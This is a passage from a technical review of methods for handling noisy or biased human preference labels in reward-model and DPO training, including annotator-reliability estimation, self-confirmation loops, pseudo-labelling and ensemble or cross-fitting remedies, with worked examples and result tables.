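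The update still converges if the model is wrong, but to the wrong reliability. Suppose the true values are p = 0.9 and η = 0.75 for every pair. If the model's margins are too small and it gives p = 0.8, the estimate of η converges to 0.83. If it's overconfident and gives p = 0.99, the estimate converges to 0.70. If it has learned the reverse preference and gives p = 0.1, the estimate converges to 0.25, so a fairly good annotator looks worse than random.

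The proof also requires an annotator to be equally reliable on every pair. Suppose an annotator never mislabels clear pairs, where p = 0.95, but mislabels 40% of close pairs, where p = 0.6. If half of their pairs are clear and half are close, their average reliability is 0.80, but RE-PO's update would converge to about 0.996 even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. The clear pairs mostly determine the estimate, because labels on close pairs provide little information about reliability. This may be one reason why RE-PO rated most MultiPref annotators close to 1.

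Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make RE-PO trust incorrect labels, and leave that case to future work. They started from instruction-tuned models and saw no such failure. This is reassuring about those models, but the theorem doesn't explain why they avoided the failure.

Xu and colleagues prove two results about FA-DPO. The first is that, if the flip rate of every pair is known, minimising FA-DPO's loss on the flipped data gives the same language model as minimising the ordinary loss on clean data. This can't hold for pairs with a flip rate of exactly one half, because their labels carry no information.

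The other result is that, in the regression that predicts the flip rates, gradient descent shrinks the distance to the best parameters by at least a fixed proportion at each step. This result assumes that the language model's preference probabilities are already correct, that the features and parameters are bounded, and that no feature is a combination of the others. The best parameters give the true flip rates only if real mistakes follow a logistic regression on the chosen features.

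FA-DPO can learn the preferences if the flip rates are correct, and the flip rates if the preferences are correct, but neither theorem covers the case where both start out wrong.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the starting point seemed to matter. On HH Golden with 20% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 77.0% to 85.0% accuracy without the warm-up that trains the flip model first, and 96.8% to 98.6% with it. The data and the loss were the same, so the difference came from the order of training. Each run made only one pass through the data, so some of the gap may reflect unfinished training rather than a different final solution.

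### Mistakes that everyone makes

In the cases so far, the true preference is among the solutions that fit the data, provided that annotators are right more often than not. That condition fails when most annotators make the same mistake. A well-known example of a shared mistake is the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most then say it is more likely that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

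Reward models can learn annotators' mistakes. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that reward models often give too much weight to length and to agreeing with the user, and too little to factual correctness. It names unreliable annotators as a major reason.

Suppose that for some type of question the honest answer is always better, but 75% of annotators choose the one that agrees with the user. The product formula allows two extreme explanations. Either the agreeable answer is always better and η is 0.75, or the honest answer is always better and η is 0.25. The usual assumption that annotators are mostly right rules out the second explanation, which is the correct one.

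Reweighting the annotators doesn't help. If each annotator chooses the agreeable answer between 65% and 85% of the time, any weighted average of their rates also falls in that range. EM can make matters worse, because if nine annotators usually choose the agreeable answer and a tenth usually chooses the honest one, EM will give the tenth the lowest estimated reliability.

Some methods allow for annotators who make the same mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an approach that sorts annotators into groups, estimates one answer per group, and then combines those answers as if each came from a single annotator. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this was more accurate than ignoring the groups. The approach helps when one group's mistakes are independent of another's. If everyone makes the same mistake, there is only one group, so there is no other group to compare it with.

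Fixing a shared mistake requires information from outside the labels. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability that each choice reflects a cognitive bias. They multiply the reward margin for that comparison by a number β between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when the estimated probability is high. Unlike an annotator's reliability, β depends on which answer the person chose, so two choices by the same person can get very different weights.

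Their main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice questions covering 29 biases. For each question, they paired the correct answer with one that reflects the bias, and created labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B. The table shows how often the resulting models gave the correct answer:

| Biased labels per correct label | Same β for every label | β set by the judge |
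|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B was right 42.4% of the time, so ordinary training on the biased labels almost entirely removed an ability the model already had. Lowering β equally for all labels, or choosing it at random, did no better. Uniform lowering would not be expected to help, because a constant multiplier changes the scale of the margins but not which answer scores higher.

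The judge's β can weaken a biased label but not reverse it. If two answers start with equal scores and there are three biased labels for every correct one, the correct label needs more than three times the weight of each biased label to outweigh them. This may be why performance fell when the ratio rose to five to one.

The gains depended on how well the judge detected each bias. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 checked examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge's verdicts were backwards, and reversed those verdicts.

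These annotators were simulated and their questions had known answers, so the judge could be checked. When annotators share a preference for long or agreeable answers, that is harder to check, and a language model may have the same preference, as AlpacaEval 2's judge does for length.

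## How does a model come to confirm its own biases?

A reward model can learn a bias from its annotators even if training treats every label as correct. Estimating the true labels can also reinforce the bias, because the reward model's current scores help to decide which labels count as mistakes. If the scores are biased, the method may treat the labels that would have corrected them as mistakes, a loop called self-confirmation. Methods that give doubtful labels less weight do less damage than methods that reverse them, which turns them into evidence for the bias.

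### Soft weights delay correction

Suppose a reward model learns early in training to favour long answers too strongly. An annotator then correctly chooses a short answer that the model gives a 1% probability of being better. With η = 0.8, the label pushes the reward margin towards the short answer with a strength (w − p) of 0.029, compared with 0.99 in ordinary training.

The push is weak, but it never reverses while η stays fixed above one half. If every annotator chooses the short answer on pairs like this, the model will eventually come to favor it too. If each label moves the margin by a small amount in proportion to its push, raising the model's probability for the short answer from 1% to 50% takes about seven times as many labels as in ordinary training. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 44 times as many.

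When annotators disagree, the model's initial belief still doesn't affect its final one. If 70% of them choose the short answer and the reliability η is fixed at 0.8, the updates toward the two answers cancel only when the model gives the short answer a probability of 83%. Soft weighting with a fixed reliability therefore slows the correction of a wrong belief but doesn't strengthen that belief.

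The error can still persist if its correction is delayed long enough. Many preference datasets get only one or two passes in training, which may not be enough to correct it. Because all pairs train the same network, strong gradients from pairs where the long answer really is better can also outweigh weak gradients from pairs where it isn't.

### Hard relabelling can make an error permanent

With η = 0.8, hard relabelling reverses any label to which the model assigns a probability p below 20%. Training on the reversed label then pushes the margin away from the annotator's choice with strength p.

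Suppose again that every annotator chooses the short answer. If the model starts at 25%, the method keeps the labels and training moves the model towards 100%. If it starts at 15%, the method reverses every label and training moves the model towards zero. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help, because the method would reverse their labels too. At 15%, soft weighting would still push the model towards the short answer, with a strength of 0.26.

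Hard relabelling also turns large majorities into unanimous ones. If 85% of annotators choose one answer, ordinary training moves the model's probability for that answer towards 85%. Once the probability passes 80%, the other 15% of labels fall below the threshold, and the method reverses them as well.

Discarding suspect labels can also reinforce a model's biases. Das and colleagues' cautious variant drops any label to which the model gives a probability below 50%, so all the remaining labels agree with the model's predictions. This worked well on images with randomised labels, where the model's predictions were a good guide to which labels were wrong, but it would work badly on preference pairs where the model itself has the bias.

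### Assuming too many mistakes

A method that overestimates the flip rate makes the reward model overconfident. If a share s of annotators choose an answer, and the method assumes each label is correct with probability η, the fitted probability that the answer is truly preferred is (s − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1), capped at 1. The table shows the result for three values of η.

| Share choosing the answer | η = 0.9 | η = 0.8 | η = 0.7 |
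|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| 60% | 63% | 67% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| 80% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

If 70% of annotators choose an answer for its length and none of them make mistakes, correcting for label noise with η = 0.8 raises the margin between the two answers from 0.85 to 1.61. The order of the answers stays the same, but length can now outweigh almost twice as much of whatever else the reward model values.

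Re-estimating η doesn't necessarily correct this. With 70% agreement on every pair, the average posterior weight is exactly 0.8, so the M-step leaves η unchanged. Only pairs with more than 80% agreement would be evidence that the assumed flip rate was too high.

### A flip rate that depends on the model's own margins

FA-DPO estimates a flip rate for each pair, partly from the reward margin of the language model it is training. If the model becomes overconfident about some kind of pair, the regression that predicts the flip rate can respond to that overconfidence by treating the conflicting labels as annotator errors.

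Suppose the model gives a certain kind of short answer a 1% chance of being preferred, but 60% of annotators choose it. If the regression can identify these pairs, the best-fitting flip rate is 60.2%, because 0.398 × 0.01 + 0.602 × 0.99 = 0.6. The labels for and against the short answer then cancel out, and the model stops learning from them. In ordinary training, their net push towards the short answer would be 0.59.

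When the flip rate exceeds one half, the push from each label reverses. Xu and colleagues call this self-correction, which it is if the model is right. In this example, a flip rate of 55% would make the net push favour the long answer, but only with a strength of 0.0002. Even if the model gave the short answer a probability of 20%, the strength would be 0.0045. The reversal therefore mostly stops the model's error from being corrected and barely strengthens it.

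This failure also requires features that identify the pairs on which the model is wrong. The margin feature measures the model's confidence, which may be justified on most pairs. If the problem pairs are a tenth of all confident pairs, and annotators contradict the model on 10% of the rest, the fitted flip rate for the whole group is only about 15%. The labels then still push the model in the right direction, though slowly. FA-DPO also uses length as a feature, so the risk is greater if length marks the problem pairs too. There is no sign of this failure in Xu and colleagues' results. Accuracy on test pairs rose when the regression used all its features, although the test labels may share some of the model's biases.

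### Marking down annotators who disagree

Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability can treat a minority's consistent preference as unreliability. Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the longer answer and 40% always choose the more accurate one. Every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.8. In each round, the method refits the reward model with the reliabilities held fixed, then sets each annotator's reliability to the average posterior weight of their labels.

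Suppose every pair sets a long answer against a more accurate one. In the first round, 60% of the labels favour the long answer, and the method estimates a 67% probability that it is better. It gives the majority's labels a weight of 0.89 and the minority's a weight of 0.67, then uses these weights as the labels' reliabilities in the second round. The likelihood now keeps rising as the probability of the long answer approaches 1, so the reward model becomes certain that the long answer is better. The minority's reliability then drops to zero, and the method treats each of their votes as a vote for the long answer.

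Suppose the two groups conflict on only a fifth of the pairs, and everyone agrees on the rest. The first round still gives 67% on the conflicting pairs, but agreement on the other pairs raises both groups' reliabilities. The estimate then falls back towards 60%, the actual share of votes.

| Round | All pairs conflict: reliabilities (majority, minority) | Probability of long answer | A fifth conflict: reliabilities (majority, minority) | Probability of long answer |
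|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.80 | 67% | 0.80, 0.80 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.89, 0.67 | 100% | 0.98, 0.93 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.00, 0.00 | 100% | 1.00, 0.98 | 61% |
| Limit | 1.00, 0.00 | 100% | 1.00, 1.00 | 60% |

#### When the likelihood favours writing off the minority

We can tell which outcome the data favour by comparing how well the two end states predict the labels. Let c be the share of pairs on which the groups conflict and m the minority's share of the labels. Let H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), which is the average log loss when a model assigns probability x to an event that happens with probability x.

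- If the method trusts everyone, it predicts the agreed pairs perfectly and gives the conflicting pairs a 60–40 split. The average loss is c × H(m).
- If it writes off the minority, it predicts the majority perfectly and gives the minority a reliability of 1 − c. The average loss is m × H(c).

Suppose a minority gives a share m of the labels and disagrees with the majority on a share c of the pairs. Trusting everyone gives a loss of cH(m), and treating the minority as unreliable gives a loss of mH(c), where H is the binary entropy. With m = 40%, these losses are 0.135 and 0.200 when c = 20%, so trusting everyone is better. When c = 50%, they are 0.337 and 0.277, so treating the minority as unreliable is better. Since H(x)/x falls as x rises, the two losses are equal exactly when c = m. The likelihood therefore favours treating the minority as unreliable whenever c exceeds m.

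Smaller minorities are at greater risk. A group that supplies 10% of the labels loses out once it disagrees with the majority on more than 10% of pairs. The method also ignores the group's members on questions where nobody disputes their judgement. A minority that disagrees with the majority on half the pairs gets a reliability of 0.5, the same as someone who clicks at random.

The algorithm can settle on the worse of the two end states because it stops at the first peak in the likelihood that it reaches. With a 40% minority and a starting reliability of η = 0.8, it treats everyone as reliable until conflicts make up about 47% of the pairs, even though treating the minority as unreliable gives a higher likelihood once conflicts reach 40%. A different starting reliability would change the 47% threshold.

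#### How far the example applies

The example makes several assumptions:

- Annotators never waver, and each one has a single reliability for all pairs.
- Both groups label the same mix of pairs.
- The reward model gives all conflicting pairs the same probability and doesn't know who is asking for the answer.
- Each round refits the reward model completely.

Real annotators waver, which makes it harder to tell a consistent minority from a careless one. Smaller updates slow the process but don't change its outcome when every pair conflicts. With only one EM step per round, the reward model's probability for the long answer passes 98% in the fourth round.

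This process also requires annotators to have separate reliabilities. If they all share one, the likelihood never favours certainty over a 60–40 split, and when every pair conflicts the estimate stays at 67%. RE-PO uses a single reliability when a dataset lacks annotator identities, so it avoids singling out minorities in those datasets.

The method amplifies whichever preference is more common, whether it is right or wrong. If 60% of annotators preferred accuracy and 40% preferred length, the same steps would remove the preference for length. The labels alone don't show whether the less common preference is a mistake.

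RE-PO's low reliability estimates for some MultiPref annotators could reflect either noise or a consistent minority taste. Cao and colleagues still found a group of annotators with low estimates when they varied the model and the starting reliability (from 0.80 to 0.99). They treat these annotators as noisy and describe them as inconsistent with the model's "evolving preferences", but that description fits both explanations. Because the group persists across starting values, it appears to come from the data, but this doesn't show why its members disagree with the model.

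### Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling

Image researchers ran into the same loop when they trained on pseudo-labels. In semi-supervised learning, only a few images have labels, so the network's predictions serve as labels for the rest. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. The paper cites earlier work that had already named the problem. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) countered it by separating the network that produces the labels from the one that learns from them, and a 2016 study of emotion recognition called it noise accumulation.

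Arazo and colleagues trained a network for ten epochs on the labelled images, then applied Tanaka and colleagues' relabelling method to the unlabelled ones. The table shows the validation error on CIFAR-10 with 500 or 4,000 labelled images. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, which makes its predictions less confident.

| Training method | Error, 500 labels | Error, 4,000 labels |
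|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch of 100 | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, pseudo-labelling may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained on the labelled images alone had a test error of 43.64%, although it also had the benefit of dropout and extra image augmentation. An ordinary batch of 100 contained only about one labelled image, so the network was trained almost entirely on its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's confidence on the images it got wrong rose sharply during training, and that both remedies reduced it.

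Soft pseudo-labels did not prevent confirmation bias in Arazo and colleagues' experiments, partly because the loss also rewarded certainty. It kept two terms from Tanaka and colleagues, one for certainty and one for balance between the classes. With 500 labels and only a small weight on the balancing term, raising the weight on certainty from 0.1 to 2 increased the error from 22.94% to 83.96%. Similar problems could arise with preference data, where the balancing term can't stop a reward model from always preferring the longer answer.

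Early mistakes seem to matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of the final pseudo-labels and found that it was worse with fewer labels. Adding pseudo-labels from clustering helped more when they came early in training. A reward model initialized from a language model already has biases before it sees any preference labels, so if a method starts correcting labels immediately, those biases will affect which of the first annotations it treats as wrong.

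Unlike the unlabelled images in these pseudo-labelling experiments, every preference pair has a human label that can contradict the model, although that label may be wrong. A reward model ends up in a similar position to the pseudo-labelling network only when the method reverses, discards or attributes to noise most of the labels that contradict the model.

### Models that reward their own answers

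The loop is easiest to see in some recent methods that train language models without human labels. The model answers the same maths problem many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with most of the others. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues warn that such training can collapse because the model's own signal easily creates a "self-consistent illusion". In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens, using problems with known answers so they could compare every reward with the correct one.

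Two simple rules reward a model's attempts at a problem for agreeing with each other. Self-consistency gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches the most common answer and 0 to the others. The frequency rule gives each attempt a reward equal to the share of attempts with the same answer. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which 10 give the same wrong answer, 4 are right and 2 give another wrong answer. Self-consistency gives the 10 wrong attempts a reward of 1 each and the 4 right ones nothing. The frequency rule gives those 10 attempts 0.625 each and the right ones 0.25. Training with either rule makes the model repeat its most common mistake more often.

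#### Three measures of the loop

Tan and colleagues use three measures:

- **Reward noise** is the average difference between the reward an attempt received and the correct reward. In the example, it is 88% for self-consistency and 59% for the frequency rule.
- **Self-feedback bias** shows how closely the rewards follow the model's own judgement. It is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used and the reward the model would have given itself, so it equals 1 for both rules.
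- **Symmetry bias** shows whether the errors favour wrong answers. It takes the total reward withheld from right answers, divides it by the total reward given to wrong ones, and subtracts the ratio that random errors would produce. A negative value means that the method gives too much reward to wrong answers.

To separate these effects, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways. More reward noise slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. At a fixed noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones. Stronger self-feedback helped when the model's most common answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

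They then trained the model with self-consistency and corrected some of its rewards using the known answers. Without corrections, the final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting 10% of the rewards given to wrong answers raised it to 66.6%, correcting 30% to 75.4%, and correcting all of them to 96.0%. Correcting every reward withheld from a right answer raised it only to 74.8%. Part of this difference arises because self-consistency makes errors only when the most common answer is wrong, so it always rewards at least as many wrong attempts as it fails to reward right ones. But the controlled experiment, which held the total noise fixed, also suggests that rewarding wrong answers does more harm than failing to reward right ones.

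#### The ensemble remedy

Tan and colleagues' remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains several copies of the model and pools their answers. By default it uses two copies, each trained on a different part of the problems. The reward combines the self-consistency and frequency rules, relying more on self-consistency when the copies are confident in the same answer and more on frequency otherwise. RLER also trains on fewer attempts when the copies disagree, and it merges the copies into one model at the end.

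The main test trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model and evaluated it on six sets of competition problems. The arithmetic test used the smaller model. The table gives average accuracy, then the share of problems the model solved at least once in 8 attempts (competition) or 16 attempts (arithmetic). Intuitor, one of the rival methods, rewards a model for its own confidence.

| Training | Competition: average | Competition: at least once | Arithmetic: average | Arithmetic: at least once |
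|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 | 41.5 | 89.2 |
| Frequency | 27.1 | 31.6 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| Self-consistency | 33.0 | 47.1 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| Intuitor | 33.7 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 61.5 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 | – | – |
| RLER, two copies | 37.5 | 52.8 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| Correct rewards | 38.9 | 55.5 | 93.2 | 95.5 |

The results for self-consistency on arithmetic show self-confirmation most clearly. Average accuracy rose by 16 points, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. The model had become more consistent, but it no longer found correct answers to many problems it could previously solve.

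RLER reduced the damage but did not remove it. On the competition problems, it scored 6.2% higher than the best rival in relative terms and 3.6% lower than training with correct rewards. The first version of *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL* (2025) reported a 13.6% gain, before the team added Intuitor and Co-rewarding to the comparison. On arithmetic, RLER remained 24 percentage points behind training with correct rewards. When the team trained another model on questions from many subjects, RLER beat Co-rewarding by only 0.3 points on a multi-subject test.

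Pooling answers from an ensemble of copies helped most. On arithmetic, self-consistency scored 57.4%, and the same rule applied to the pooled answers scored 67.6%. But the copies all start from the same model, so an error they share at the beginning can look like agreement. Training them on different problems made them more varied at first. On the competition-style training problems, 40% of the way through training, the pooled majority was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the average copy, but by the end the gap was only 2.1 points.

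## What limits self-confirmation when no label can be trusted?

When most pairs have only one label, a method has little besides the reward model's own scores to judge that label by, so it can't remove self-confirmation completely. It can limit the problem by controlling when the scores start to count, how far an estimate can move, which model does the scoring, and what the labels are compared with. Each of these controls has a drawback, usually extra computation or a slower response to wrong labels.

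### Correcting labels too early

A method that corrects labels from the first step relies on a model that has learned little about the annotators' preferences. The usual remedy is a warm-up before correction begins, as Tanaka and colleagues used with images, because networks tend to learn general patterns before individual errors. Correct labels on similar pairs push the network's parameters in the same direction, while scattered mistakes partly cancel them. If 20 of 100 similar pairs have wrong labels, the net push equals that of 60 correct labels when the model scores both responses in each pair equally. Once the network has learned the pattern, most of the remaining loss comes from the 20 wrong labels, and the network starts to memorise them.

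Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO with and without its warm-up on HH Golden, with 20% of the labels flipped. They also varied how many batches the flip-rate regression and the language model each train on before training switches to the other.

| Batches per turn (flip rates, language model) | Accuracy, no warm-up | Accuracy, warm-up | Win rate, no warm-up | Win rate, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
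| 20, 20 | 84.96 | 98.56 | 57.35 | 70.04 |
| 20, 50 | 77.00 | 98.40 | 53.20 | 82.90 |
| 50, 50 | 83.16 | 96.80 | 76.85 | 82.90 |

Plain DPO reached 83.53% accuracy on the same data, so without the warm-up, FA-DPO ranked pairs about as well as a method that ignores label errors. But the warm-up works only if the starting model is already roughly right about the pairs where it contradicts the labels. That is easier on HH Golden than on most datasets because its pairs are clear-cut.

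*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had no such starting model. It trains a reward model for simulated robots on comparisons of short clips of movement. If the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 0.9, it gives every flipped label at most 0.1, so labels with very low probabilities must be wrong. RIME therefore leaves out labels whose probability is below a cut-off, which starts lenient and tightens during training, and reverses any label with a probability below 0.001. This reasoning fails if the model is wrong about some correct labels, as a new model will be.

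RIME therefore gives the reward model a warm start. Before any comparisons arrive, it trains the model to predict a curiosity bonus, which is larger when the robot reaches a state unlike those it has visited. The table shows the average score for walking and the average success rate for pressing a button, each over five runs.

| Method | Walking, 10% flipped | Walking, 30% flipped | Button, 10% flipped | Button, 30% flipped |
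|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

On the walking task, the filter did little without the warm start. It helped on its own on the button task, which had twenty times as many comparisons, so a good start seems to matter most when labels are scarce. With the warm start and 30% of the labels flipped, RIME's success rate on the button task was 51.4% when it only left labels out and 80.0% when it also reversed some. This hard relabelling was fairly safe here because the flips were random and the threshold was extreme.

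The curiosity bonus contains nothing about human preferences, so, unlike a pre-trained language model, it can't pass on a bias. Warm-up doesn't protect against mistakes that annotators share. If annotators favour long answers on every kind of prompt, the network will learn that preference early because it is a general pattern.

### Letting an estimate run away

Soft weights never reverse a label while the annotator's reliability, η, stays above one half. But re-estimation can push η below one half, as it did for the minority when 60% of annotators always chose the longer answer and 40% always chose the more accurate one.

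A prior on η slows self-confirmation by acting like imaginary labels added to each annotator's record. Suppose the prior is worth 40 labels, 36 of them correct. An annotator with 20 real labels, whose average posterior weight is 0.5, gets an estimate of (10 + 36) / 60 = 0.77. With 400 real labels and the same average, the estimate is (200 + 36) / 440 = 0.54. The prior therefore protects annotators with few labels, but not a prolific annotator with unusual tastes.

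A floor protects everyone equally. In the 60–40 example, with every pair in conflict, the majority's reliability rises to 1 and the minority's stays at the floor, f. The model's probability for the longer answer then settles at 0.6f / (2f − 1), or at 1 if that is larger:

| Floor on η | Probability of the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 100% |

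Only a high floor on η helps much, but it also gives careless annotators too much influence. Someone who clicks at random should have η = 0.5 and no influence. With a floor of 0.9, each of their labels still pushes the margin with a strength of 0.4 when the model is undecided, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training.

RE-PO has no prior or floor, but it starts η at a chosen value and updates it gradually. Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback prompts with different starting values and update rates (α), changing one setting at a time from η = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

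| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| η starts at 0.9, α = 0.1 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 14.7 |
| η starts at 0.99 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 12.3 |
| η starts at 0.75 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 12.4 |
| η starts at 0.55 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| α = 0.001 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 12.9 |
| α = 0.01 | 30.1 | 27.2 | 13.6 |
| α = 0.5 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| α = 1 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 12.8 |

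Starting at 0.9 scores four points higher than starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, which all score within half a point of one another. Cao and colleagues explain that starting at 0.99 trusts wrong labels for too long, while starting at 0.55 treats the data as so unreliable that learning slows. These effects should make the score fall gradually on both sides of the best value, which it doesn't. The raw win rate also hardly varies and peaks at 0.75, so part of the advantage of 0.9 is probably luck.

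Slow updates keep η close to its starting value. At α = 0.001, that value takes almost 700 batches to lose half its influence, compared with seven at α = 0.1. The two slowest rates had raw win rates below plain DPO's 28.6, so keeping η close to its starting value can hurt performance. But these runs used one reliability for the whole dataset, so they didn't test whether slow updates protect a minority of annotators.

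### Scoring a label with a model that trained on it

A model that has trained on a wrong label has already begun to fit it, which makes the label look more plausible. Cross-fitting avoids this by scoring each label with a model that has never seen it. A developer could:

1. Split the pairs into five parts, keeping pairs with the same prompt together.
2. Train five reward models, each on a different four of the parts.
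3. Score each part with the model that did not train on it, and compute the posterior weights from those scores.
4. Train the final reward model on all the pairs with these weights.

Suppose a model trained on a mistaken label assigns that label a probability of 0.6, and a model trained without it assigns 0.1. With η = 0.8, the label's posterior weight is 0.86 under the first model and 0.31 under the second. Holding out every label once takes five extra training runs, each on four fifths of the data.

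RE-PO gets some of this benefit automatically because it computes each weight before it updates the model on that pair. On the first pass through the data, the model has therefore not yet trained on the label it is scoring, though the earliest weights come from the least-trained model. On later passes, the model has already trained on every label.

Splitting the data by annotator would go further, because the model scoring a person's labels would not have been trained on any of them. This should reduce the inflated agreement that may explain why RE-PO rated most MultiPref annotators close to 1. It would also make people with unusual but consistent tastes look less reliable.

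#### A second network

Co-teaching, a 2018 method from image classification, trains two networks together. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss and passes them to the other to train on. The networks start from different random parameters and make different mistakes, so one network's errors in choosing examples don't directly affect its own training.

Pan and colleagues tested co-teaching on labels for single answers, with 20% of the training labels flipped. On three datasets, co-teaching raised R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that a model's predictions explain, by only 0.02 to 0.03 over ordinary training. Every method in the test trained a small network on the same frozen language-model features, which limited how different the two co-teaching networks' mistakes could be.

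#### Why separate models can share a bias

Reward models usually have the same problem in a milder form. Developers often start every model in an ensemble from the same language model, so the copies differ only in the added output layer, the order of the data, or the part of the data they see. If the language model's internal features make length easier to detect than factual accuracy, every copy will more easily learn that long answers win, and their agreement will reflect their shared starting point.

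Averaging more copies doesn't remove the error they share. Suppose half the variance of each model's scoring error is shared by all the copies and half is independent. Averaging two models then reduces the variance to 75% of a single model's, and averaging ten reduces it to 55%, but no number of models brings it below 50%. Training can also make the copies more alike, as happened with Tan and colleagues' ensemble. Starting from different companies' language models should help more, but these models learn from overlapping text.

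Cross-fitting has the same limit. If annotators prefer agreeable answers 75% of the time, they will do so in all five parts of the data, and all five models will learn that preference.

### Judging labels by a standard that moves with the model

Another option is to compare labels with something that training cannot change. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, uses a frozen embedding, which represents each answer as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and can leave some labels out.

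The comparison uses optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. Here the sets are the labelled answers and the model's predictions. The mismatch between a label and a prediction is the squared distance between the two answers' embeddings plus the loss of the prediction on that label. Ordinary optimal transport matches every item, but partial transport matches only a share κ, called the mass quota, and training ignores the rest.

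Suppose five answers are each labelled good or bad. A, B and C are near-paraphrases of one another, and so are D and E. The squared distance is 0.1 between answers in the same group and 4 between answers in different groups. C's label is wrong.

| Answer | Label | Model's probability of "good" | Cost of matching the label to its own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| B | good | 0.8 | 0.22 |
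| C | bad | 0.7 | 1.20 |
| D | bad | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| E | bad | 0.2 | 0.22 |

Matching all five labels has a total cost of at least 2.10, and the model has to learn from C's label. With κ = 0.8, the lowest-cost way to match four labels leaves out C's, for a total cost of 0.89. Without the distance term, C's "bad" label could be matched to the prediction for D at a cost of 0.22, and leaving out D's label would give the same total cost as leaving out C's.

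However, the reward model's predictions are still half of the comparison. If the model gave A, B and C each only a 20% chance of being good, the optimal matching would leave out the correct label of A or B. The quota limits this damage because the method can never leave out more than a share 1 − κ of the labels, however confident the model becomes.

The table separates the two parts of the method, again with 20% of the training labels flipped. The figures are R² on clean test labels.

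| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Every label matched, with embedding distance | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| Some labels left out, no embedding distance | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM (both) | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Leaving labels out accounts for most of the gain, and the embedding distance adds another 0.01 to 0.03. The best rival method was close behind on UltraFeedback, at 0.456. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train chat models and had an AI judge score the answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, SelectiveRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe answers from 72.7% to 74.5%.

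The standard is also not fully independent of the noisy labels. The embeddings in the main tests came from an existing reward model, which may have learned the same biases from its own preference data. The quota came from Cleanlab's estimate of the share of wrong labels, and on HH-RLHF that estimate would make the method ignore 39% of the data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when systematic errors look like a real preference. The matching also adds computation and worked best with batches of about 512 examples.

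### Verdicts that drift during training

A model's judgement can also drift as it trains on its own labels. One safeguard is to make new labels depend partly on old ones. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then name the better one.

ConsistRM uses pseudo-labels instead of human labels as its training targets. The model judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The method averages the eight verdicts, adds the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels, and takes the sign of the total as the new pseudo-label. Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, for an average of −0.25, while two of three earlier pseudo-labels favoured the second, for an average of +0.33. The total is +0.08, so the second answer stays preferred. If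 the total is zero, training skips the pair.

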